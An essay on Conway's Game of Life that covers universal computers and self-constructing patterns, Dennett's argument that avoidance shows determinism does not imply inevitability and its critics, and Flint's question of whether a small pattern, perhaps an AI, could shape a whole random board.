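Gosper's gun emits a glider every 30 generations, so the gliders in its stream are 7.5 cells apart along the diagonal. A designer can treat each position in the stream as one bit, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. *Building a computer in Conway's game of life* uses streams with one position every 60 generations, which leaves enough room for two streams to cross without colliding.

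Gates rely on collisions that leave nothing behind. Lancaster University (2022) gives NOT as a simple example. A gun fires gliders across the path of the input. If an input glider arrives, it and the gun's glider destroy each other, and the output is 0. If no input glider arrives, the gun's glider continues and the output is 1.

An AND gate has two inputs, A and B. The gun's stream crosses B's path and then A's, and the output is whatever continues along A's path.

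| A | B | What happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The gun's glider passes both crossings | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | B and the gun's glider destroy each other | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | The gun's glider passes B's path and destroys A | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | B destroys the gun's glider, so A gets through | 1 |

When both inputs are 0, the gun's glider is left over and could wreck another part of the machine, so an eater at the end of its path removes it. NOT and AND gates can build any logical function, but a computer also needs memory. One way to store a bit is to cross two glider streams at right angles, timed so that they can collide in either of two ways. A gap in one stream switches them to the other kind of collision, which continues until a gap in the other stream switches them back.

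### Rendell's Turing machine

A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and an internal state. At each step, it looks up the current state and symbol in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A universal Turing machine can simulate any Turing machine whose description is written on its tape. Given enough tape and time, it can compute anything that any computer can.

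In *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life*, Rendell (2014) explains how he built both kinds from guns, gliders and other oscillators. His first machine, from 2000, has three states and three symbols, so its table has nine entries. Each entry is a loop with places for eight gliders, which take 240 generations to go round. One place gives the direction, three give the symbol and four give the next state. A pattern that Rendell calls a fanout copies the gliders as they pass. One copy goes round the loop again, and the other heads for an exit that a gun's stream keeps closed.

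To look up an entry, the machine sends one spaceship along a row of the table and another up a column. They collide beside the entry's loop and leave a block, which a nearby oscillator turns into a glider. That glider opens a gap in the stream blocking the exit, just long enough for eight gliders to get out.

The tape consists of two stacks, one on each side of the head. When the head moves, the machine pushes a symbol onto one stack and pops one from the other, which has the same effect as sliding the tape past the head. Each stack cell traps gliders between two streams of other gliders, and a trapped glider reverses direction when it hits either stream.

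A glider's round trip between the walls must take a multiple of 30 generations, so that the glider meets the streams at the right moment, and a multiple of 4, so that it is in the right phase. The smallest common multiple is 60, but a glider travels only 7.5 cells in the 30 generations of a one-way trip, and the walls must be a whole number of cells apart. The shortest workable round trip is therefore 120 generations, with the walls 15 cells apart.

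Rendell's universal machine, completed in 2010, covers 12,690 by 12,652 cells and takes 18,960 generations per step. In one test, it simulated a smaller machine that doubles a string of three symbols in 29 steps. The universal machine took 6,113 steps, or about 116 million generations, which Rendell's laptop ran in under two minutes. Multiplying four by four took 57,108 steps, or about 1.08 billion generations, which ran in 21 minutes.

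That machine had a fixed length of tape, so it was not strictly universal. In 2011 Rendell added two convoys of spaceships that build new stack cells faster than the machine can use them. LifeWiki's *Fully universal Turing machine* gives the starting pattern as 692,013 live cells in an area of 81,157 by 81,133.

Conway had solved the problem of finite memory differently in his own proof that Life can compute anything, published in 1982. He stored a number as the distance between a block and the machine, which could push the block away or pull it back with gliders. The block can move as far as necessary, so the machine never runs out of memory, but each extra binary digit doubles the distance the block may have to travel.

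Later computers are easier to program. Hackaday's *A Computer In The Game Of Life* (2020) describes one with 64 bytes of memory and an arithmetic unit that performs eight operations. Nicolas Loizeau had built an earlier version in 2016. The most recent computer listed in LifeWiki's *Universal computer* is the 323, a 32-bit processor with 15 registers, which an enthusiast known as "blah" released in December 2024.

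### Computing is not building

Computing and constructing are different abilities, though Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life* mentions Turing machines and universal constructors together as things that Life can simulate. Rendell's first machine can compute, but it cannot build even an eater, because it only rearranges gliders within its own circuits. Eight gliders aimed at one another can build a Gosper gun without computing anything.

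Neither ability means that a machine can work in surroundings its designer did not choose. Rendell designed his machine for an otherwise empty board. The gun appears only if nothing else gets in the way of the eight gliders.

### Building with gliders

A slow salvo is a series of gliders that all travel in the same direction and hit a simple target, such as a block, one after another. Each collision changes the target, which settles before the next glider arrives. A designer can therefore lengthen the delay between two gliders by any number of generations without affecting the result, or by any even number if the target alternates between two forms, as a blinker does. Many other glider constructions need precise timing, with gliders arriving from several directions at once.

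A slow salvo can build anything that a timed collision can, as *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* explains. The salvo first builds a set of still lifes. One more glider then sets them off, and they release the synchronized gliders that the collision needs.

The salvo can come from a construction arm. The arm's "elbow" is often a block some distance from the machine. Some incoming gliders push or pull the elbow, while others make it send a glider sideways towards the building site. In 2015 Simon Ekström showed that a single lane of gliders at least 90 generations apart could control an arm that could build anything gliders can, with all the instructions encoded in the lengths of the gaps.

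A machine that can follow every such recipe is called a universal constructor. The name is a slight exaggeration, because some still lifes cannot be made by any collision of gliders.

### Patterns that rebuild themselves

Conway outlined a proof that self-copying patterns exist in Life, but nobody built one for decades. *New Wrinkles in the Slow-Salvo Construction Game* (2014) traces the work. In 2004 Paul Chapman built a prototype constructor that could in theory build anything that gliders can build, including itself, but it had no way to pass on a copy of its instructions. Nobody got it to build anything but eaters. In 2009 Adam Goucher combined it with a computer, but nobody programmed the result to build even an eater.

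Andrew Wade's Gemini, published in May 2010, was the first spaceship to move by constructing itself. Its instructions are stored in streams of gliders, which control two construction arms. The arms fire slow salvos at right angles to each other to build new circuitry further along, and the old circuitry is then destroyed. A glider also reappears in a new place with different live cells, but that results from Life's rule acting on five cells, whereas Gemini has separate machinery that follows stored instructions.

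The first replicator, which makes copies of itself in a line, followed in 2013 and needed only one construction arm. Later designs were simpler. By about 2015 a complete Demonoid, a self-constructing spaceship that travels diagonally, needed 48 still lifes, and a version from June 2017 had 19 for each construction arm.

Goucher completed the 0E0P metacell in 2018. A metacell is a large pattern that behaves like a single cell of an automaton, so a grid of them can run Life, or another rule, on a larger scale. Brice Due built an earlier one, the OTCA metapixel, in 2006 (Ghassaei 2020). It is 2,058 cells across and takes 35,328 generations to simulate one generation of a single cell. A metapixel that represents a dead cell is still full of machinery, so metapixels have to cover the whole board before the simulation starts.

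In Goucher's design, a dead metacell is empty space, so a metacell that dies destroys itself completely. When one is due to be born, its neighbours build it and give it a copy of the recipe. According to *New Tools for Self-Construction* (2018), each simulated generation takes 2^36 real ones, or about 69 billion. In *Sample metapatterns made of Calcyman's metacells*, a forum discussion from before the design was finished, Goucher expected the grid spacing to be the square root of that number, or 262,144 cells. Golly, the program most enthusiasts use to run Life, could not run a metacell through a full cycle in a reasonable time.

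A single 0E0P metacell programmed with a suitable rule fills the board with copies of itself. Replication alone is not much of an achievement in some automata. *Fully self-directed replication* points out that under Edward Fredkin's parity rule, every pattern makes copies of itself, including a photograph of Fredkin. Life's rule does not itself copy patterns, so the metacell has to contain the machinery and instructions for copying itself.

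### Any buildable pattern from 15 gliders

Complicated patterns usually take many gliders to build, because each glider in the recipe adds only a little information. In 2015 someone claimed on the Life forum to have intercepted a signal about a huge spaceship that could be built from 386 gliders. The story was nonsense, but Goucher saw that the number was plausible, because if 385 gliders could build a universal constructor, the distance to one more glider could encode the entire blueprint.

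The machine that eventually did this measures the distance by halving it repeatedly. Suppose it sends a glider along a diagonal towards an approaching object D cells away. The glider moves at 1/4 of a cell per generation and the object at 1/12, so the gap closes at 1/3 of a cell per generation and they meet after 3D generations. If the collision sends a glider back, the return trip takes another 3D generations. The object moves D/2 cells closer in those 6D generations, halving its distance, and the machine can repeat the measurement.

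Each measurement also shows whether the distance, in suitable units, was odd or even. If the distance starts at 13 and is halved each time, rounding down, the distances are 13, 6, 3 and 1, which are odd, even, odd and odd. The machine therefore reads the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, which are the binary digits of 13 from right to left. Each extra bit roughly doubles the starting distance required.

The first design, in June 2018, needed 329 gliders. One bit value pulled a block closer, and the other destroyed it and sent a glider sideways. These two operations are enough to produce a slow salvo. Designers then replaced most of the stationary circuitry with switch engines, which take few gliders to build but leave a trail of debris as they move. In 2020 a newcomer, Daniel Vargas, found a way to use only four switch engines, which reduced the total to 17 gliders.

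Until then, people had mostly assumed that the constructor could clear away its own remains. Pavel Grankovskiy worked out the details and posted a complete 16-glider recipe on 9 November 2022. Another improvement reduced the count to 15, the last figure given in *New Tools for Self-Construction*. The trails of debris are astronomically long, but they repeat, so the constructor builds spaceships that travel along the trails and delete them. Something at the far end destroys each ship when it arrives.

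The example pattern displays a decimal counter. Its recipe has 1,665,791 bits, of which only 58,173 build the counter. About 1.27 million build a more efficient decoder and construction arm, and much of the rest is for cleanup. The distance between the gliders, measured in cells, is a number with more than 500,000 digits. No computer could run this, so the demonstration encodes only 28 of the bits in the distance and supplies the others through extra streams of spaceships.

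### From universality to agency

These results support the premises of the quick argument. If we can write an agent's reasoning as a program, a pattern in Life can run it on an otherwise empty board. We could also put a simulated world on the tape for the agent to explore. The agent might see, move and make repairs in that world, but none of this would affect the Life board outside the machine.

Rendell notes in *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* that a Turing machine communicates with the outside only through its tape. Its input is whatever is on the tape at the start, so it cannot detect, move away from or remove a block a hundred cells away, however much information about blocks its program contains.

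The proof of universality does not require the machine to resist damage. If a stray glider removed one glider from a loop in Rendell's table and did no other harm, the fanout would copy the gap as reliably as it copies a glider. That entry of the program would be wrong from then on. Most collisions would do more damage.

A defender of the argument could reply that universal constructors provide much of what is missing. Gemini moves, and a constructor can make eaters to shield itself, copy itself in case one copy is lost, and destroy old machinery. The 15-glider machine has something like a sense, since it sends out gliders and uses what comes back to measure an object's distance. The same board could also hold a computer to select among these actions.

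These machines show that patterns in Life can build as well as compute, but each machine acts on objects that its designer knew about in advance. Each glider in a slow salvo is aimed at what the previous collision should have left. An extra block on the building site can make one collision go wrong, and then the remaining gliders hit the wrong target. The distance measurement works only for a particular kind of object approaching on a particular path. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* discusses an alternative in which a machine would build and destroy every possible pattern in turn until it received a signal to stop. This would be difficult because it is hard to destroy a pattern without knowing what it is, and some patterns would release spaceships too fast to catch.

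A machine could instead examine the site before building, by sending gliders down neighbouring lanes, working out from the results what was there, and then choosing a recipe. Universality guarantees that the machine could do the calculation, but not that the gliders would reveal enough about the site. The gliders would also disturb whatever they hit. A glider that strikes a blinker, or a block that another glider has already hit, can set off a chain reaction that releases several more gliders. Whether a constructor can work amid debris therefore has to be tested by experiment. The ability to carry out any transformation on a region, whatever it contains, is a separate property that computer scientists call physical universality, and being able to compute anything does not imply it.

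The 15-glider machine scores very differently on Krakovna and Kumar's two measures, retargetability and robustness. It is extremely retargetable, because moving four of the gliders makes it build something else. This alters very few cells, although describing the new distance may take over a million bits. But the machine has almost no robustness. One block in the path of the gliders that measure the distance would spoil the result, and in ordinary ash a glider would probably hit something within a hundred cells.

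A constructor that cannot sense its surroundings might still work on one kind of random board. By 1992 Rich Schroeppel and others had considered an infinite board on which each cell starts live with a very small probability. After a few generations, nearly everything left is a block or a blinker, with huge empty spaces in between. Gliders are much rarer, but chains of collisions would eventually produce slow salvos of every length. Schroeppel conjectured that one of these would be a replicator, a long fleet of gliders heading for a single distant block. It could follow its fixed recipe for a very long time because almost nothing nearby would get in the way.

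## The avoider: Dennett on avoidance in a deterministic world

A replicator that follows a fixed recipe lasts only until something gets in its way. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett was interested in patterns that last because they can deal with obstacles. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he used them to argue that not everything in a deterministic world is inevitable. Many people fear determinism because they think it makes everything they do inevitable, so if Dennett is right, they have one less reason to fear it.

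### Cells, gliders and designs

In *Elbow Room* (1984), his earlier book on free will, Dennett asked which kinds of free will are worth wanting. He discussed Life in "Real Patterns", a 1991 paper about whether things such as beliefs really exist. Mind Matters' *Can a Game Prove That Computers Could Really Think?* (2018) quotes his view that every philosophy student should know Life intimately.

Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we count each cell's neighbours and apply the rule. This always gives the right answer, but it is slow. From the design stance, we recognize an eater with a glider approaching on the right path, and predict that the eater will destroy the glider and soon return to its original form. This is quick, but the prediction fails if, say, a second glider arrives before the eater has recovered. From the intentional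 stance, we treat a thing as having beliefs and goals. Dennett imagined a chess computer built from Life cells, whose next move we could predict by asking what a good player would do.

Enthusiasts mostly work from the design stance. *Determinism and Inevitability* (Steward, 2006) explains Dennett's point that a board a million cells on each side has 2 to the power of a trillion possible starting states, far too many to search by trial and error. People instead combine objects whose behaviour they know. In one of Dennett's examples, a glider hits a boat, and the debris travels round a track and restores the boat.

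Dennett described evolution in similar terms, which annoyed some critics. *Why would Mother Nature bother*, in the London Review of Books, criticized the "blatant anthropomorphism". Such language is less of a problem in Life, because a reader can replace the phrase "the eater repairs itself" with a list of cell states.

### The argument

Dennett defines determinism as the thesis that at any instant there is exactly one physically possible future. Steward sets out his argument in five steps:

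1. Some deterministic worlds contain avoiders, which avoid harms.
2. Therefore, avoidance happens in some deterministic worlds.
3. Whatever something avoids is avoidable, or "evitable".
4. Therefore, in some deterministic worlds, not everything is inevitable.
5. Therefore, determinism does not imply inevitability.

Dennett takes "inevitable" literally, to mean "unavoidable", so he thinks we should ask who or what cannot avoid the outcome. A better-designed pattern may be able to avoid a collision that a block cannot.

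Dennett gives the obvious objection to an imaginary opponent, Conrad. Conrad says that real avoidance means changing something that was going to happen into something that doesn't happen, and that on a Life board, whatever was going to happen always does. Dennett replies with the example of someone who sees a baseball coming and ducks. The ball was never really going to hit, because the sight of it caused the person to duck, but we still say that the person avoided it. Conrad could insist that if our world is deterministic, nobody has ever really avoided a baseball, but he would then be using "avoid" in a much more demanding sense than most people do.

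Dennett also distinguishes determinism from fatalism, which he described in an interview with Reason as "determinism with you left out". If fatalism were true, the ball would hit the person whether they ducked or not. Life is not fatalistic in this sense. Suppose an eater sits between a block and a glider that would otherwise destroy the block. The block survives, but if we rerun the board without the eater, the glider destroys it.

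### What an avoider needs

The first step is a stronger or weaker claim depending on what counts as avoiding. In Steward's summary of Dennett, avoiding includes eating an attacker, deflecting it, moving away from it, and repairing the damage soon afterwards. By that standard, the ordinary eater and the boat with its track are both avoiders, but they respond only when something hits them. A pattern that detected a threat at a distance and moved out of its way would be more like the person who ducks. Steward's examples do not include such a pattern, but the argument does not require anyone to have built one in Life, because the first step is about deterministic worlds in general.

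Gliders are particularly hard to dodge. If a pattern had an outpost that sent a warning when a glider went past, the warning could not get ahead of the glider through empty space, because the glider already moves at the diagonal speed limit there. The warning would have to take a faster route through live cells laid out in advance. A slower threat, such as the object whose distance the 15-glider machine measures, would leave time for a warning.

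An avoider has to respond to a threat, and its response has to be what keeps it from harm. A glider that happens to pass an eater at a safe distance survives, but it has not avoided the eater, because it did not respond to it. The glider that turned back when Beer's four extra cells were beside it did respond to its surroundings, but nothing ahead would have harmed it. To check for avoidance, we need to know what would have happened without the threat and what would have happened without the response.

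### Could it have gone otherwise?

Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, treat such questions formally. They represent a possible world as a function f(x, y, z, t), which is 1 if there is matter at that place and time and 0 if there isn't. The history of a Life board is the same kind of function with one fewer spatial dimension.

To decide whether something was possible, we choose a set of worlds, X, and see if it happens in at least one of them. Taylor and Dennett's main example comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted he could have holed it. If determinism is true and X contains only worlds identical to ours just before the putt, Austin misses in all of them. If X is broad enough to include worlds where he has had years of lessons, then even a hopeless golfer could have holed it. They therefore choose worlds that differ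 only slightly from the actual one.

Dennett thinks the narrowest choice of X is useless for understanding anything. By that standard, a steamship travelling at 20 knots can't travel at 25, because it is travelling at 20.

In the example of the block and the eater, if X includes boards where the eater is a few cells further from the glider's path, the glider reaches the block on some of them, so the block could have been destroyed. If the boards in X differ only in how far along its path the glider starts, the eater consumes the glider every time, and the block could not have been destroyed. Someone who says what could have happened in Life therefore has to say which boards they mean, just as Krakovna and Kumar have to specify a set of contexts.

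Taylor and Dennett treat causes in the same way. When we say that Betty's tripping Arthur caused him to fall, we usually mean at least that her tripping him was necessary, so that in similar worlds where she doesn't trip him he doesn't fall, and that it was sufficient, so that in similar worlds where she does he falls. They think incompatibilists, who hold that free will and determinism cannot both exist, often confuse necessity with sufficiency. The complete starting board is sufficient for everything that follows, including the block's survival, but much of it may have nothing to do with the block. The eater is necessary for the block's survival, because without it the glider would have hit the block.

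Taylor and Dennett also argue that true randomness would add no worthwhile opportunities. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes their comparison with chess computers, whose "random" numbers come from a fixed procedure and repeat exactly each time the machine restarts. They say that nobody could tell these numbers from truly random ones in practice.

### Two senses of "inevitable"

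Steward accepts for the sake of argument that patterns in Life avoid things, but denies that Dennett's conclusion follows. When incompatibilists say that everything is inevitable in a deterministic world, they mean everything that happens. The collision between the glider and the block did not happen, so calling it evitable does not contradict them.

She then tries to repair the argument by suggesting that a harm counts as avoidable only if it could have happened, and that if it could have happened, what happened instead was not inevitable. This works if "could" refers to slightly different starting boards. But "inevitable" roughly means that nothing else could have happened, so it has the same two senses as "could". The block's survival was not inevitable in the broad sense, because the block is destroyed on some similar boards, but it was inevitable in the narrow sense, because only one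 history follows from the actual board. Dennett has shown only that determinism does not imply inevitability in the broad sense, which few incompatibilists would deny.

Dennett would ask again who was unable to avoid the outcome. The universe is not an agent with an interest in avoiding anything, so he thinks it makes no sense to call something inevitable for the universe. Steward replies that a word's origin does not determine its meaning. "Impossible" comes from a verb meaning "to be able", yet we apply it to events that don't involve anyone's abilities. We can likewise say that a Life board was bound to develop as it did.

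*Does Determinism imply Inevitability?* (2023) defends Dennett by assigning inevitability to the design level, where things such as eaters can avoid harm, rather than to the physical level. This explains why his sense of "inevitable" is useful, but it doesn't rule out Steward's impersonal sense, which needs no avoider, so her objection stands.

Steward also doubts that possible worlds capture what we mean by "could". A complete beginner might hole the putt by luck in some similar worlds, but we wouldn't say the beginner was able to hole it. Steward thinks Austin was claiming an ability he had in the actual world, even though he missed. Likewise, a pattern isn't an avoider just because it escapes damage on some similar board, since debris might simply miss it there. Dennett can distinguish skill from luck by looking at how the pattern responds across many boards, but Steward would say that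 these responses are evidence of an ability, not what the ability consists in.

She concludes that if only one future is physically possible, the avoided harms could not have happened. We can still call what an eater does avoidance, as long as we don't imply that the harm was possible. She thinks our world does contain alternative possibilities, and that we would need a very good reason to believe it was deterministic.

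### A fixed past

John Martin Fischer agrees with Dennett that people can be morally responsible in a deterministic world, but in his review of *Freedom Evolves* he objects that Dennett dismisses the narrow sense of possibility too quickly (Fischer 2003). Scientists often ask what the laws of nature allow without holding the whole past fixed, partly because they don't know all of it. But Fischer argues that when people decide what to do, they picture several paths branching from their actual past. A benefit on one of those paths matters to a decision only if the person can "get there from here".

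Each state of a Life board has only one possible future under the rule. If an avoider moves left in generation 100, it also moves left on every board with the same first 99 generations, unless something breaks the rule. Dennett's other boards have different pasts, so in Fischer's view they were never options for the avoider.

The Consequence Argument makes this more precise. Let P be a description of the starting board and L a statement of the rule. Together they imply that the avoider moves left. If it had moved right, P or L would have been false. The avoider has no power over either, so it could not have moved right.

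*Dennett and Taylor's Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument* (Gustafsson, 2020) examines their reply. Dennett and Taylor object to a rule they find in the argument, that anyone with the power to cause an event also has the power to cause any event it logically implies. On their account, Betty has the power to cause Arthur's fall if, in nearby worlds, he falls only when she trips him. His falling at noon implies that somebody falls at noon. But somebody would fall at noon whatever Betty did, so she doesn't have the power to cause that.

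Gustafsson shows that the argument doesn't need this rule. If Betty tripped Arthur at noon, it would be true that somebody fell at noon, whether or not she caused it to be true. In the same way, if the avoider had moved right, P or L would have been false, whether or not the avoider caused that. He then adds two premises: nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, the remote past might have been different, and nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, the laws of nature would be false. It follows that nobody in a deterministic world can do otherwise.

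A defender of Dennett has to reject one of this argument's two premises or the reasoning that connects them. Running Life from a different starting board and toggling a cell halfway through a run are both useful ways to study an eater. But the first changes the past and the second breaks the rule once, so neither gives the eater a second future from the same board under the same rule.

In another reply, Dennett compared the Consequence Argument to a bad argument that mammals do not exist. The bad argument is that every mammal has a mammal for a mother, so there can be no first mammal, and there has not been time for an infinite line of them. Its mistake is to require a sharp boundary in a gradual process. Gustafsson answers in a separate paper that the Consequence Argument does not rely on a vague boundary. This is especially clear in Life, where each board determines the next exactly.

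Dennett mainly responded by asking why the narrow sense should matter. Ackermans (2017), in *Compatibilism and the Basic Argument*, quotes Dennett's complaint that Fischer gives no reason for insisting on fixing the past "down to the last electron". In *Natural Freedom*, his 2005 reply to critics, Dennett accepts that some definable kinds of free will are incompatible with determinism, and asks whether they matter. He and Fischer could therefore agree about what happens on every Life board and still disagree about whether an avoider with only one possible future lacks anything worth having.

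Ackermans suggests, as a compromise, that when we make a decision we hold fixed only the part of the past we know, because nobody knows all of it. Many possible worlds fit that knowledge, and in some of them we choose differently. An avoider in Life would be in the same position, because it is too small to store the whole board. This explains how a decision-maker can treat several options as open without making a logical error. But Fischer was asking whether the options really are open, and the avoider's ignorance of the rest of the board does not make more than one future possible.

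### Where the avoider came from

Alfred Mele objected with an example in which Ann and Beth have the same psychology, but a neuroscientist gave Beth some of her crucial mental states. Mele thinks this difference in their pasts can make Beth less autonomous. Dennett replied that the example relies on mere logical possibility, and he doubted that such cases tell us much about real people.

In Life, a person could place an avoider on a board by hand, and a soup might produce the same arrangement by chance. If the two boards are identical from then on, the two avoiders will respond to every threat in the same way, so they are equally good at avoiding harm. If one is less autonomous, the difference must lie entirely in its past.

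Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, distinguishes causation from control by contrasting remote control with ballistic trajectories. Someone who fires a cannonball causes its flight but cannot steer it once it has left the cannon. Similarly, a person who sets up a Life board and then leaves it alone causes everything that follows, but when a threat appears, only the avoider itself can correct its course.

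Galen Strawson, interviewed by Sommers (2003) in *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, has a more general objection about moral responsibility. He argues that what people do depends on how they are, and that nobody can be ultimately responsible for how they are, whether or not determinism is true. An avoider's responses likewise depend on an arrangement of cells that it did not choose. Dennett's argument about avoidance does not answer this objection, because an eater can protect a block without deserving credit.

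## The control question: can a small pattern decide the fate of a large board

An avoider protects only itself or something nearby. In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Flint (2021) asked whether a pattern that starts in one corner of a huge random board can determine what the whole board eventually looks like. He suspects any pattern able to do this would have to be a kind of AI. Several readers replied that a fixed routine might be enough.

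### Flint's question

The board has 10^30 rows and 10^30 columns. A designer sets every cell in a 10^20 by 10^20 square in the top left corner. The other cells start at random, and the designer has to commit to the corner without seeing them. After 10^60 generations, the whole board should look as much as possible like a giant smiley face. Flint's control question is whether anyone could achieve this.

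The corner holds 10^40 of the board's 10^60 cells, or one part in 10^20, but that is still enough room for about 10^30 copies of Rendell's fully universal Turing machine. A signal moving at Life's maximum speed could cross the board 10^30 times in the time allowed. But the number of generations is the same as the number of cells, so a single machine working through the board patch by patch would have an average of one generation per cell. A successful pattern would almost certainly need many machines working at once.

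A commenter called gwern suggested the shortcut of drawing the face inside the corner and walling it off with still lifes. Flint ruled this out by defining the target over the whole board. He had in mind something like an AI that is built in a single room and eventually rearranges the galaxy.

The face cannot be solid, because a live cell surrounded by eight others dies. A designer could shade an area with blocks separated by single empty rows and columns. This arrangement never changes, and four in every nine of its cells are live. "Looks like a smiley face" therefore has to refer to the pattern of light and dark areas seen from a distance.

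### Opponents in the random region

Richard Kennaway pointed out that no pattern in one corner can succeed against every possible filling of the rest of the board. Suppose the rest is empty except for the opposite corner, which holds a copy of the designer's pattern turned through 180 degrees. The whole board then looks the same after a half turn, and it keeps this symmetry forever because Life's rule is the same in all directions. A smiley face lacks this symmetry, so the designer's pattern can never produce one on this board.

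Charlie Steiner raised a more general version, in which the random region contains a rival pattern whose target is a frown. Two patterns with different targets cannot both succeed on the same board. If the control question required success in every case, this conflict would make the answer no, regardless of how hard it is to control a board.

Flint therefore changed the question to require success on most boards only. He sets the threshold at 99 per cent or more of the possible fillings in the main text, and at 1 per cent or more in an appendix. The difference matters less than it seems to, because under either threshold the pattern must recover from practically everything that goes wrong. If the board has N patches, and each has a small independent chance q of causing a disaster the pattern cannot repair, the pattern succeeds with probability of about e^(−Nq). Nq can then be at most about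 0.01 for 99 per cent success and about 4.6 for 1 per cent, so the tolerable failure rate per patch differs by a factor of about 460. With patches of 100 by 100 cells, N is 10^56, so q has to be below about 10^−58 for the 99 per cent threshold and 5 × 10^−56 for the 1 per cent threshold.

Krakovna and Kumar's definition of robustness left open how to measure the size of a set of contexts. The revised question also provides a measure, because its contexts are all the ways of filling the rest of the board, and each is equally likely.

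### How many boards the corner can reach

Each cell in the corner can be live or dead, so the designer can choose among 2^(10^40) starting patterns. The whole board has 2^(10^60) possible states. For any one filling of the rest of the board, each choice of corner leads to exactly one final board, so the designer can reach at most 2^(10^40) of them, and almost every board is out of reach. A board is also out of reach if it contains an orphan, a pattern that can occur only at the start.

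Flint addresses this by asking only for a board close to the target and choosing a target with low Kolmogorov complexity. Closeness alone would not be enough. Suppose a board counts as close if at most a tenth of its cells differ from the target. About 2^(0.47 × 10^60) boards lie that close to any given board. Even if none of these groups overlapped, the reachable boards would be close to no more than 2^(0.47 × 10^60 + 10^40) targets, a vanishing share of all possible targets. Most targets look like random noise, and a corner of 10^40 cells cannot hold the information needed to specify one, even roughly. A low-complexity target such as a smiley face avoids this problem because a few lines of code can specify it.

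The harder requirement is that a single corner must work for nearly all the fillings, bringing an enormous number of different boards to nearly the same result. Life's rule does not forbid this, because many boards can share a successor. A reversible rule would forbid it, because every board would have exactly one predecessor.

### What chance puts in the rest

How likely is a rival? Oscar Cunningham answered with a quick estimate. A particular pattern of n cells has a chance of 1 in 2^n of appearing at any given place on a random board. If the board has A cells, there are about A places where it could appear, so the expected number of copies is

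A / 2^n

This equals 1 when n is the base-2 logarithm of A. For Flint's board of 10^60 cells, n is about 199, slightly more than the 196 cells in a 14-by-14 square. We should expect about ten copies of any particular 14-by-14 pattern, but the chance of finding a particular 15-by-15 pattern is about one in 54 million. Cunningham used 10^120 cells, apparently taking 10^60 as the length of a side, and got 399.

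| Cells on the board | Size of pattern expected once | As a square |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10^25 | 86 cells | 9 by 9 |
| 10^60 | 199 cells | 14 by 14 |
| 10^120 | 399 cells | Almost 20 by 20 |

The first row is a board from an older online discussion, *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI*, where someone supposed that a random board 7.6 trillion cells on a side would contain an AI somewhere. Others thought it far too small, and the estimate supports them. The questioner then switched to a board whose side is too large to write in ordinary notation. That board would contain vast numbers of AIs by chance, and several people expected wars between them.

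Squaring the number of cells only doubles the size of pattern we can expect, so Cunningham's larger figure hardly affects his conclusion that no intelligent rival is likely. The 15 gliders that can build anything take up 330 cells if we include their dead borders, and they need astronomical stretches of empty space between them. Flint calculated that we would expect an intelligent pattern of a billion specified cells to appear by chance only on a board of about 2^1,000,000,000 cells. Cunningham replied that the pattern would also need protection from its surroundings, perhaps a border a million cells thick with blocks scattered thinly through it, which would increase the area from a billion cells to about four trillion.

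The estimate counts copies of one exact pattern, so if many different patterns would do the same job, chance will produce one of them sooner. It also doesn't account for small patterns that may grow into large ones. Finally, it applies only to the starting board. Life then destroys most of what was there and makes a few kinds of object, such as blocks and blinkers, far more often than chance would.

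The random region could cause trouble even if it contained nothing intelligent. A commenter noted that on a large enough board the ash would include glider guns. Cunningham agreed, but thought most guns would cause chaos that immediately destroyed them, and the rest would fire into an eater. A machine that cleared away the eater would suddenly have a stream of gliders coming towards it.

*Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* raises a worse possibility, that some fairly simple pattern can spread through anything in its path. If it needed fewer than about 199 cells, Flint's board would probably contain it from the start, and the designer's corner would have to defeat it. Nobody knows of such a pattern. But in a trillion random boards, we should expect to find a particular pattern only if it has at most about 40 cells, or slightly more if the boards are large, so the searches enthusiasts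 have run so far are weak evidence about rarer patterns.

### The AI hypothesis

One way to answer the control question is to build an AI in the corner that collects information about its surroundings, forms hypotheses and acts to bring about the smiley face. Flint's AI hypothesis is that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so by "perception, cognition, and action that are recognizably AI-like". He adds that the pattern must be capable of arranging things into an arbitrary simple shape, which excludes an exploding star, since it affects a region much larger than itself but cannot be set to explode into a smiley face.

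If the hypothesis is true, we could define AI by influence instead of intelligence. People usually measure intelligence by how an agent responds to what it observes. This requires fixed channels for observations and actions, which a pattern in Life doesn't have. But we can ask whether a pattern's starting state largely determines the later state of a much bigger area without first deciding where the pattern ends or what it perceives. Flint acknowledges that it may be hard to predict whether a given pattern has this property.

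Flint thinks this property reflects something basic about the physics of a world. A chair or a glider gun does not tend to reshape everything around it, and in some worlds perhaps nothing can. He compares AI to a nuclear reactor, a clumsy collection of parts that works only because the laws of physics permit chain reactions.

Defining AI by its influence leaves out some obvious cases. Donald Hobson, another commenter, pointed out that someone could build a very intelligent system whose goal is to affect the future as little as possible. That system would fail Flint's test on purpose. An AI running inside Rendell's machine would also fail it.

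### Could a fixed routine do it?

The commenter Gurkenglas described a plan that involves no general intelligence. The designer surrounds the corner with thick walls and waits 10^40 generations for the rest of the board to settle. Ships then go out and shower the ash with gliders. This restarts activity in the ash but should leave it simpler in the long run. Repeating this 10^10 times takes 10^50 generations, a ten-billionth of the time allowed. After that, probes identify and dismantle whatever is left, and a builder draws the face on the empty board. Gurkenglas called this a bundle of programmed responses, closer to the AI in an ordinary computer game.

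The plan depends on a wall that stops everything, and nobody has built one. Cunningham added that the probes would be difficult too, because a probe that hits something unexpected makes more debris.

Lionel Levine, who also thought the task needs no AI, compared it with drawing a picture on the tape of a Turing machine. A short program can draw the picture on the rest of the tape, whatever was there before, because the head overwrites each symbol. In Life, a pattern that erases another is made of the same kind of cells, and each can damage the other.

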